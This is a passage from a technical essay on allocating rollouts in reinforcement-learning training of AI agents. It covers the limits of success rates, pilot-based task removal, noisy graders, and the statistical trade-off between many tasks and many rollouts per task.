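In their household tests, 39 of the 100 groups were uniform, so even perfect prediction could have saved at most 39% of the work in that sample. They found a correlation of at most 0.42 between early divergence and varied outcomes, so divergence explained less than a fifth of the variation. A trainer who used divergence to decide which groups to stop would have to let some uniform groups finish or stop some useful ones. Stopping useful groups is more likely when the decisive choice comes late, as when two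 agents read the same files for 20 turns and then choose different fixes.

### Why mixed outcomes don't show reliability

These methods all use the mix of outcomes on a task to decide where rollouts are useful. This helps training, but a success rate has the same limitation as pass@k. A 50% rate doesn't show whether the policy has one strategy that works half the time or alternates between one that always works and one that never does. A grader that passes and fails patches at random would also produce that rate.

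An allocation rule based only on success rates always gives such tasks close to the maximum number of rollouts. The argument for Pilot-Commit takes the difference between $g^+$ and $g^-$ as given. With a random grader, that difference is due to chance, so the update can be large but have no useful direction. Kim and colleagues call noisy rewards an immediate open problem for their method, and Nguyen and colleagues also leave them to future work.

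Confirming that a strategy is reliable would often take more rollouts on the tasks these methods drop. Sixteen successes in 16 attempts rule out only success rates below about 79%. If the true rate is 90%, the model still has a 19% chance of succeeding in all 16 pilot rollouts, and Pilot-Commit would then remove the task permanently. With eight pilot rollouts, the chance is 43%. Kim and colleagues justify the removal by showing that 81.2% of the problems that GRPO solved every time in one pass were also solved every time in the next. That is reasonable for saving compute, but nearly a fifth of the problems that had seemed solved had at least one failure in the next pass.

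A method designed to test reliability would count rollouts per strategy instead of per task. It would keep rerunning a promising strategy until the comparison was clear, even if the policy rarely chose that strategy, for instance by branching from a saved state. These rollouts would often produce small updates or none.

### Spending 8,000 rollouts in two ways

Suppose a trainer has 8,000 rollouts and can attempt either 1,000 tasks 8 times each or 100 tasks 80 times each. For simplicity, assume the policy doesn't change while generating the rollouts, the rollouts are independent, and the grader is correct.

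| What we want to know | 1,000 tasks, 8 rollouts each | 100 tasks, 80 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one task, if it is really 50% | ±35 points | ±11 points |
| Which of two strategies is better on one task (60% against 50%) | right 61% of the time | right 82% of the time |
| Average success rate over all tasks of this kind | ±2 points | ±6 points |
| Smallest average gap between two shared strategies that we would usually detect | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
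| Number of tasks with at least two successes, if the success rate is 1% everywhere | 3 | 19 |

The margins are 95% intervals. In the second and fourth rows, the policy uses the two strategies equally often. "Usually" means 80% of the time, using the same 5% test as before. The third row assumes that success rates differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the fourth assumes that one strategy's advantage over the other varies by 20 points.

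Using more tasks gives a better estimate of anything the tasks have in common. With only 100 tasks, most of the uncertainty about an average comes from which tasks happened to be in the set, and more rollouts on the same tasks don't reduce it. If a strategy's advantage were exactly the same on every task, both plans would detect a gap of about three points.

More rollouts per task help answer questions about a particular task. The last row is the most relevant to lucky successes. At a 1% success rate, both plans produce about 80 successes. With 8 rollouts per task, nearly all of them are the only success on their task, so the trainer has no second success to compare them with. With 80 rollouts per task, 19 tasks have at least two successes, and the trainer can check whether the successful rollouts did the same thing.

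Training on many tasks also guards against overfitting. Cao and colleagues trained their computer-use agent on just 32 tasks. Its training reward rose steadily, but its accuracy on validation tasks hardly improved. They attribute this to the tasks being hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. The small number of tasks may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

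However, extra tasks can take a lot of work to prepare. In the datasets that Song and colleagues used, every real software issue had its own container image, so 1,000 issues would require building and checking 1,000 environments. Artificial bugs can share images, and one set of 14,103 bugs needed only 114. But bugs planted in the same repository may also share faults in their tests.

A trainer can combine the two plans by training on many tasks and reserving some rollouts for repeated tests. Five per cent of a 64,000-rollout run is 3,200 rollouts, enough to run 40 tasks 80 times each. That would give fairly precise success rates for those tasks, and reading the transcripts could show whether the same strategies keep working.

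### A stable average over unstable tasks

An evaluation of robot agents illustrates the difference between estimating an average score and estimating the score on each task. It used six rollouts for each of 54 task variants, 324 in all. The mean score was 34.59, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 30.65 to 38.51, about 3.9 points either way.

If the resampling redrew only the rollouts within each variant, the range for a typical single variant would be $\sqrt{54}\approx 7.3$ times as wide as the range for the average, or about 29 points either way. The range for the average would then apply only to these 54 variants, since a different set could be easier or harder. In that case, the evaluation could clearly separate this agent from one that averaged 45 on the same variants. But if the agent scored 20 on one variant and 50 on another, its true scores on the two could easily be the same.
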